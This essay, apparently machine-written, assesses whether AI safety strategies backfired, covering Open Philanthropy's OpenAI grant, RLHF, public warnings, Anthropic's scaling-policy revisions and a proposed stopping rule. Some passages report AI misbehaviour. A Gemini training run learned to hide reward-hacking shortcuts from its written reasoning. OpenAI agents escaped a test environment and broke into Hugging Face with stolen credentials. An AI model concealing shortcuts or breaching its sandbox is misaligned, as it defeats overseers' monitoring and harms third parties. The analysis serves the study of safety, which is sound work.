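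The mechanism is competition, since each new laboratory gives the others a rival and a company that pauses to be careful may fall behind. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google rushed out its own chatbot within months. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of the leading companies wrote that each company is "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

The clearest case of the community's money going to a laboratory is Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. It said it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, which would let it influence OpenAI's approach to safety, rather than from the money.

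The grant was significant at first, making up nearly a quarter of the roughly $130 million that OpenAI says it received in total donations. But Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, more than 30 times the grant. If the grant sped up OpenAI, it probably did so in the two years before Microsoft invested. Nobody has shown whether OpenAI would have shrunk, found another donor or turned to investors sooner without the grant.

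It is even harder to judge how much the influence was worth. In November 2023, after Karnofsky had left, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to quit, and Altman was back within five days. Critics can reasonably take this as a sign that board seats give little control when a company's investors and staff oppose the board. It is weaker evidence about 2017 to 2021, when private advice may have changed decisions that outsiders never heard about.

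Defenders say that powerful AI was coming anyway. Google had the researchers, the computers and the money, and it had published the design behind today's language models in 2017. On this view, the community could only choose whether careful people would help build it. Anthropic's chief executive argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that staying out would have deprived people of AI's benefits or left the technology to authoritarian governments. Anthropic aimed for a "race to the top", in which companies would compete on safety. The employees' statement gives this defense some support. In it, they asked the US government to back international work on tools for slowing AI development, and fewer people in the laboratories might have signed it if the community had stayed out.

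In the same essay, Amodei wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve AI. This strengthens the critics' case, because Anthropic is now one of the companies setting that pace, although Amodei was not admitting that founding it had been a mistake. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, that Anthropic is progressing at about twice the historical rate. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate.

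To settle the dispute, researchers would need to know when comparable systems would have appeared without these laboratories, and how carefully somebody else would have built them. Building the systems earlier could do good overall if the laboratories were much more careful than other builders, but could be disastrous if they were no more careful. Researchers could use internal records from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to estimate the timing, by checking when each company raised its spending and which rival it was worried about. The records would be much less useful for estimating how a company that never existed would have behaved.

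### A safety technique that made better products

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began partly as safety research. People repeatedly pick the better of two outputs from a system. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the system to produce outputs that this model scores highly. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used the method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, with about 900 human judgments and no written definition of a good backflip. They wanted a method that could work without such a definition because many human goals are just as hard to define.

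The method also makes language models much more pleasant to use. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. Later that year OpenAI used RLHF in ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million users within about two months, and investment in AI rose sharply. Critics conclude that RLHF, a safety technique, helped start the boom that safety researchers feared.

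The evidence for the first half of this story is good, though the comparison with GPT-3 exaggerates the effect of RLHF alone. OpenAI had also trained the smaller model on example answers that people wrote, and this simpler step produced part of the gain. ChatGPT was also free and easy to use.

Christiano replied to the critics in a January 2023 essay, arguing that companies would soon have made useful chatbots by other means, and that holding the technique back would have hidden what the models could do and made later progress more sudden. He also thought researchers had to get the simple method working before they could study harder problems, such as supervising a system whose work people can't check. The boom also led governments to pay attention, which the community had wanted. Britain held the first international AI safety summit a year after ChatGPT came out.

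A company could test part of the accusation by giving randomly chosen users the same underlying model with or without RLHF and counting how many come back. Within weeks it would know how much RLHF adds to the product's appeal. It still couldn't tell how investors would have reacted to a clumsier chatbot in 2022, or whether a boom two years later would have been safer. The question still matters in practice because people now raise the same worry about research on how models work internally and about tests of what they can do.

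### Warnings that created opponents

The public part of the campaign grew quickly in 2023. Thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Two months later hundreds of experts, including the heads of the leading laboratories, signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Opposition followed. In 2024 technology companies and investors campaigned against a California safety bill, and the governor vetoed it. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. According to Transformer, Leading the Future, a network of pro-AI political committees backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million and claims to have raised $140 million.

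On April 10, 2026, someone threw a firebomb at Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had written about the risk of extinction from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages in the public chat of PauseAI, a protest group. PauseAI condemned the attack. One arrest can't show whether frightening arguments make violence more likely, and Transformer points out that decades of climate activism have not produced the violence against oil executives that one might have expected.

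The commentator Anton Leicht worries that a clumsy popular movement would squander the community's two main political assets, its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation. Alex McCoy, an organizer at the advocacy group Humans First, answers that Congress will deal with AI one way or another and that organized groups will shape the result. He thinks the result will omit the safety community's concerns if the community stays out.

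Defenders can add that companies usually fight rules that would cost them money, even when the rules' supporters are polite. The opposition came after the warnings, but that doesn't settle whether the warnings caused it, because AI had also become an enormous business by then. Vance's speech and the fundraising by Leading the Future also followed an election that put a party skeptical of technology regulation in power.

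There is better evidence that the warnings have failed to persuade than that they have backfired. In a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI. Researchers could learn more by randomly showing voters either alarming or moderate messages and measuring their opinions some weeks later. Politicians and donors are harder to study this way because there are few of them and they respond to one another. Comparing states would also be hard, since advocates presumably choose the message they expect to work best in each one.

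### Where failure shows within months

Developers can recognize a backfire much more easily when testing one training method. They can train a model with the method and a similar model without it, measure the same behavior in both, and know within months whether the method backfired.

Google did something close to this by accident. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of misbehavior, such as a plan to take a shortcut by earning a good score without doing the task as intended. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts mistakenly applied to the written reasoning as well. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

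The model may have been getting worse even though its reasoning alone made it appear to be improving. According to Google's fuller report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common during training. If those features track the shortcuts, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1). The heart drugs in CAST were misleading in the same way, because they improved the measurement that doctors could see.

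Google could recognize the problem because it had a way to detect shortcuts besides reading what the model wrote. It could also compare the result with a similar run in which the penalty could not affect the reasoning, and there the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The evidence is limited because the first run was small and not part of any product, and a different model might respond differently. But another laboratory can repeat the experiment, while no one can test what would have happened without the 2017 grant to OpenAI.

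Good results on narrow methods don't show whether technical research works as a strategy. A laboratory could confirm that each of its methods makes models more honest and still not know whether publishing them sped up the AI race.

### What people use in place of trials

For the large strategies, the community relies on the judgment of experts and on forecasts, some of which come from mathematical models.

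Expert interviews are a good way to find possible mistakes. In 2024 an interviewer asked 17 AI safety experts what the community had done wrong. Transformer picks out two of their main complaints, too much theory and too little contact with outsiders. Five of the 17 thought that the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably bad. The interviewer didn't ask everyone that specific question, so the other 12 didn't necessarily approve. The experts also hadn't seen a world without those companies, and they could share the same error because they were all reasoning from the same events.

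A model can at least make the reasoning explicit. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would delay the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, estimated how much time such measures would buy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these medians:

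| Measure | What it would postpone | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| A 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| The same 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| A 60–90-day wait before using each new model for AI research | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
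| The same 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months |

Anthropic's research continues during the six-week training delay, which is probably why the resulting delay is only a few days. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the resulting delay. The longer waits would have a larger effect because they would keep each new AI model from helping to build the next one. The estimates for these waits assume that they apply throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development.

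An estimate of two or three days looks far too precise at first, because the same group's forecasts have moved by much more than that. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would value above all its human software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) said that the group's earlier method had "huge weaknesses". By November the whole team expected AI to be able to replace a company's human AI researchers sometime in 2027.

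The precision is less absurd than it looks, because the delay is a difference between two dates from the same model:

delay = arrival date with the measure − arrival date without it

Subtracting one arrival date from the other cancels an error that moves both by a year, but not an error about how much one training run contributes to progress. The model's users cannot check that contribution against events because they will see only one arrival date.

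A second team, Gould and Bostock (2026), got similar answers for the waiting periods in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126. But they used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their agreement checks the arithmetic and not the assumptions. The AI Futures Project is also not neutral. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that it wants to postpone superintelligence until 2040, and an estimate that Anthropic's step achieves little suits that campaign. That is a reason to examine the assumptions, which anyone can do because the project has put its model online.

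If the model is even roughly right, the estimate can reasonably support ranking a long waiting period above a late training run for a company that wants to gain time. It can't show that Anthropic's six-week delay was pointless, because it omits any safety work the company finishes in that time and any rival that follows its example. It is even weaker evidence about whether the world is safer because Anthropic exists.

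## Would the AI safety community abandon a strategy that backfired?

If good evidence showed that one of the community's strategies had done harm, people would still have to act on it. Illinois ordered new prison visits when good evidence that such visits did harm was already public. The closest guide to what the community would do is how it has treated its own disappointing work. AI safety organizations have cut back research programs within a few years and explained why in public. But nobody had shown that those programs did harm, and the people who ended them had little to lose.

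### Research programs that their own leaders cut back

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is one of the oldest groups working on the dangers of AI. In 2017 it began a mostly confidential program to find new foundations for AI that people could reliably direct, foundations that didn't rely on the training methods behind today's systems. In December 2019 MIRI still reported "steady progress", though it was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later its director, Nate Soares, wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the program had "largely failed".

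The evidence was the leaders' own judgment. Soares and MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had lost hope in the work, partly because it was moving too slowly for the time they thought was left. Soares couldn't tell whether the theory was wrong, the problem was too hard or MIRI had carried out the work badly. Some staff left, some moved to other experiments, and some tried to rescue the program.

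MIRI later put policy and public communication ahead of research, and began arguing for an international halt to progress toward AI smarter than people. A commenter on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* praised the change but wondered whether staff hired for technical work could do the new job. MIRI took almost four years to give up the program and about three more to settle on a different strategy.

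Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how AI models work internally, changed direction faster and on firmer evidence. It had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders. These networks are meant to split a model's internal activity into many features, with only a few active at a time, in the hope that each feature will match a concept people understand. In April 2024 the team listed applying them to larger models as one of its two main goals. By March 2025 it had stopped giving the method priority, according to AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025).

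Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who belong to that team, had tested whether sparse autoencoders could help with a practical task, recognizing when a user wants something harmful. They compared the method with a linear probe, which gives each number *x* in the model's internal state a learned weight *w* and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*

A score above zero means the probe classifies the request as harmful. The team trained both methods on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources, some with unfamiliar tricks for disguising a request. The probe was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar examples. A single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. About 20 features together could, but they did clearly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the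 gap.

Smith and colleagues changed their plans after a bad result because other groups had reported similar failures on related tasks. One bad result alone would not have been enough, but they thought a real breakthrough should have produced more successes by then. They suggested that the field had put too much into the method.

They also said the model might not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the autoencoder could fail the test even if it was working properly. So they kept the method for some uses, and Google DeepMind later released a new set of autoencoders for other researchers. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), a talk on the team's new direction, emphasizes problems where researchers can check their progress on today's models.

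At both MIRI and DeepMind, the people who cut the work back had chosen it themselves, contrary to what escalation of commitment predicts. They had other research to turn to, and neither program had customers or investors. Both programs had only helped less than their leaders hoped, so no one had to admit to having made AI more dangerous.

### A review of the 2024 plan

Larger strategies are harder to end because no single team runs them. In April 2026, a researcher who had worked on the original proposal for laboratories' safety commitments published a series of essays reviewing the plan that much of the community had followed in 2024. Under this plan, laboratories would promise to stop if their systems became too dangerous, giving researchers time to use moderately powerful AI to help make stronger AI safe. Many people joined Anthropic or built tests of dangerous capabilities to carry it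 out.

The reviewer found that much of this had gone badly. Voluntary promises seemed unlikely to be kept, ambitious technical research had mostly not succeeded, AI was progressing quickly, and the US government had turned against the community's aims. The reviewer estimated that Anthropic now employed more than half of the community's talent, weighted by skill. But the reviewer did not think the situation was hopeless, partly because practical methods for controlling current models were working better than expected.

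Readers objected that this had been one group's plan, not the whole field's, and that many organizations remained independent of Anthropic, though nobody has a reliable count. The review is therefore good evidence that insiders will publicly say a plan has failed, but weak evidence of how much of the community's effort went into it.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The most important promise was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. It set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon, and listed the safeguards the company would need before its models passed them. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the original text said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fell behind. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public list of changes to the policy since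 then.

| Date | Version | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1.0 | Linked safeguards to levels of capability and implied a pause if they were not ready |
| October 2024 | 2.0 | Widened an escape clause and allowed six months between tests instead of three |
| March 2025 | 2.1 | Added and divided capability thresholds |
| May 2025 | 2.2 | Excluded some company insiders from the threats that security had to stop |
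| February 2026 | 3.0 | Dropped the pause commitment and added public safety goals and regular risk reports |
| April–May 2026 | 3.1–3.3 | Clarified thresholds, stated that the company may still pause, and let its oversight trust request outside reviews |

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a threshold. Governments had done less than it hoped. A single company could not meet some of the later requirements, such as protecting its models from the most capable state-backed hackers. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition".

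Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the old policy gave staff a reason to avoid concluding that a model was dangerous, because that conclusion could force a ruinous pause. He thought companies would do more for safety if they set ambitious but achievable goals. The old policy had worked that way once, when it got many departments to cooperate on blocking help with chemical and biological weapons. He also wrote that a voluntary pause had never been one of the policy's core goals.

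Many people outside the company had understood the policy differently. One critic who replied to Karnofsky recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees had described it as binding. Another said people had chosen jobs because of the promise. Karnofsky accepted that this was probably partly true but had seen few specific examples. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that some observers now consider labs' safety promises worthless.

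Williams and Freund were less critical in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They disliked the change at first but decided that it is better for a company to be honest about what it will do than to make a promise it won't keep. They pointed out that the escape clause had always made the promise conditional on competitors' behavior, and that Anthropic had not weakened any safeguard already in place. Their main worries were that other companies would copy the retreat but not the new reports, and that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework".

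### Evidence or convenience?

In May 2025, Anthropic added safeguards because it could no longer show that the risk of its models helping to make weapons was low. Nine months later, even after paying for a large trial, it couldn't show that the risk was high. This difficulty in measuring risk is a good reason to improve the tests or let an outsider decide the doubtful cases, but not a reason to continue when the tests come out badly.

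To justify continuing, Anthropic argued that a careful company that stops alone will fall behind careless ones. But METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had already discussed that problem in its original 2023 proposal. By 2026 Anthropic was much closer to actually having to pause. Karnofsky wrote that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years, and that meeting the requirements in that time would take a pause or something equally disruptive.

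The timing supports the critics. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have required the company to argue in detail that it had controlled the risks. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed that threshold in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and kept only a higher one, at which AI capabilities improve twice as fast as they otherwise would.

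On November 10 Anthropic told investors that it had met the higher threshold too. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company based this on what it expects from future models, not on what it has seen from current ones. The old policy had a similar threshold, which people generally took to require protection against state-backed hackers. Anthropic may therefore have dropped the pause commitment less than nine months before it came due. The current policy calls for better records, security research and systematic checks on Anthropic's models, but not for a pause.

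Yet Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new frontier models on November 30. A company that cared only about convenience would probably not have done that. Anthropic still seems willing to make some sacrifices for safety, but it seems to want to choose them when the time comes, which the original promise was supposed to prevent.

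Defenders of the policy have also changed their argument. One commented on Karnofsky's essay that voluntary promises were now very unlikely to turn into strict laws, as once hoped, so the new version relies on transparency. School officials made a similar change when they gave up on D.A.R.E. as drug education and defended it as a way to build relations with the police. As with D.A.R.E., the new aim needs its own test, such as whether a risk report ever leads a company or legislature to act differently.

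### Who would have to give something up

Many of the people who would judge the largest strategies depend on them. Karnofsky co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board, helped METR design the safety policies, and then rewrote Anthropic's. He is also married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. His arguments may still be right, and his experience is one reason to read them. But when one person can hold all these roles, the community has few experienced people left to act as outsiders.

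Funding is also concentrated. In 2020 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $4.38 million, about two-thirds of the contributions MIRI reported that year. MIRI still admitted failure, so dependence on one funder doesn't always silence people. But MIRI might have found it harder to say that Open Philanthropy's own strategy had failed.

Owning shares in a laboratory creates a more direct conflict of interest. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion, according to the company's October filing to sell shares to the public. The founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is supposed to keep the company to its mission. If a long pause cut the company's value by 30%, an employee with $3 million in shares would lose $900,000, whereas a D.A.R.E. officer whose program closed usually kept the same pay.

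Some researchers act against this interest, including the laboratory employees who signed the 2026 statement on slowing AI development. But they asked for a slowdown that would apply to every company, so each of them would give up much less than by stopping alone.

Careers can tie people to a strategy even if they own no shares. DeepMind's researchers could use their skills on other interpretability methods, whereas someone who has spent five years negotiating laboratories' voluntary promises might have to start again if those promises proved useless. One critic of Anthropic's rewrite guessed that about 60% of the community's talent and money had gone into such promises and the tests that support them. Others thought this estimate was too high.

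Much of the evidence is also confidential. Anthropic let METR study private data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its threshold by July 15, earlier than it had acknowledged. Anthropic could remove non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose any removals. According to Zinner, the missing material includes the forecasts for future models that the company's November decision is based on.

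### The dismissals at OpenAI

Confidentiality also affects what employees can safely tell outsiders. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

On October 1 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later the researchers published a letter to the company's safety oversight groups. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both accounts. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR" was his job. In the letter, the researchers said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before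 sharing material with other companies. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." It did not say publicly what the three had done. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company also answered the letter in an internal memo.

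Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI or the three safety researchers it fired are right. A company needs rules about secrets, and safety researchers can break them like anybody else. But the firings can frighten other employees whoever is right. The three wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to work and speak as they used to, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). If so, people inside the company may hesitate to report the next sign that a safety strategy is failing. OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing what its staff may share with an outside evaluator.

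### Whether self-criticism has stopped anything

The AI safety community has some advantages over the people who ran D.A.R.E. Its members publish their failures and often attach numbers and dates to their predictions. The AI Futures Project made such predictions and later admitted large faults in its method. Much of the research also moves quickly, and DeepMind's team changed course on sparse autoencoders in about 11 months.

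The community's factions also watch one another, with more expertise and energy than anyone brought to checking prison visits. In October 2026, someone leaked a draft AI bill that Anthropic had written. Safety advocates were "viscerally angry" because they thought the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the draft "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because it would have overridden so much state law.

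However, revising a draft is much easier for a company than giving up a strategy. MIRI and DeepMind did stop some work, but their leaders wrote about the failures after deciding to cut back, so the writing didn't cause the decision. No large strategy has obviously ended because of a critical essay or a set of interviews. Critics warned in 2023 that Anthropic could change its promise. After it did, one of the policy's defenders told a critic that the critic's view had "aged better than mine," but by then it was too late for the admission to change the plan.

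Published criticism may still have effects that are hard to see. A student who reads that a research method has failed may choose another one, and a donor may quietly stop giving. Researchers could look for these effects by asking new employees and donors which options they rejected and why.

### A stopping rule for voluntary commitments

A grantmaker could, for example, write a stopping rule for the strategy of persuading laboratories to make voluntary safety commitments. It can stop paying people to promote and improve these policies, though it can't end a laboratory's own policy.

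| Part of the rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Promises | By January 1, 2027, the grantmaker publishes a list of the safeguards, reports and waiting periods that five named developers have promised beyond what the law requires. |
| Observation | A developer fails if it is more than 60 days late in keeping a promise, or replaces it with one that gives less protection at the same level of AI capability. |
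| Threshold | The grantmaker ends its support if at least two of the five fail. |
| Dates | The judges report on July 1, 2027, and January 1, 2028. If they miss a date, support stops until they report. |
| Judges | One supporter and one critic of the commitments jointly choose three people. In the past three years, none of them has owned shares in, worked for or taken money from the developers or the grantmaker. |
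| Secret evidence | The judges may see unedited documents. If a developer refuses, the promise counts as broken. |
| Fallback | The money goes to work on enforceable laws and independent inspections. Staff who lose their jobs receive a year's pay. |

An early test would be Anthropic's plan to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development, due on January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Anthropic already sets some goals that are specific enough to judge. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal of building an internal system that finds ways around the company's safeguards at least as well as all its paid outside testers combined. Anthropic reports meeting this goal almost three months early, but the goal had no judge from outside the company.

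The threshold depends on which mistake the grantmaker would rather make. Suppose that, if voluntary promises basically work, each developer still has a 20% chance of failing within the year, and that the chance is 60% if they don't. If the failures are independent:

| Chance that each developer fails | At least two of five fail | At least three of five fail |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 6% |
| 60% | 91% | 68% |

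With a threshold of two, the grantmaker would drop a working strategy about a quarter of the time but rarely keep a broken one. A threshold of three would prevent most of those false alarms but keep a broken strategy nearly a third of the time. In practice, the failures would not be independent, because companies copy one another. Eleven other companies adopted frameworks like Anthropic's after 2023, and several might weaken theirs together.

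Under this rule, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy would have counted as a failure. Anthropic could object that the rule punishes a company for openly revising a promise it no longer thinks wise, which is a reason not to act on a single failure. It could also object that a company can pass by promising very little, so the grantmaker should also stop if a developer refuses to put anything substantial on the list.

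Capability thresholds would cause the hardest disputes. METR estimated from figures in Anthropic's private report that AI capabilities were improving 1.97 times as fast as the baseline, just under the threshold of 2. Suppose this estimate has a standard error of 0.3. The chance that the true figure is at least 2 would then be about 46%. A company that acts only when it is 95% sure it has crossed the threshold would wait for an estimate of about 2.5, while one that acts unless it is 95% sure it hasn't would start at about 1.5. The rule therefore has to state who bears the burden of proof, because an estimate between 1.5 and 2.5 wouldn't show with 95% confidence whether the company had crossed the threshold.

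Finding the judges would also be hard. METR has the expertise, but it needs the companies' permission to see their data, and some of its staff have worked in AI safety for years. In its summary of a test of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) discloses that it worked under an unpaid agreement, which avoids one conflict of interest, but also that Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it. Accountants or retired court judges would be more independent but would need technical help.

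Broken promises would show that the strategy was not working, but to show that it had backfired, the judges would need evidence that the promises had made things worse, for example that legislators had rejected a stronger law because they trusted the companies. California, New York and the European Union now require safety frameworks partly modeled on the voluntary ones, which is evidence that the promises helped. The sample rule would not affect those successes, because it covers only promises that go beyond the law.

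The fallback might also fail. Karnofsky sees little political interest in regulation strict enough to keep the risks low, so a grantmaker might keep supporting weak promises for lack of anything better, just as some school districts kept D.A.R.E. That could be reasonable if the grantmaker says so before the judges report. Even then, the rule would bind only the grantmaker. Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, so it could easily carry on as before without the grantmaker's help.
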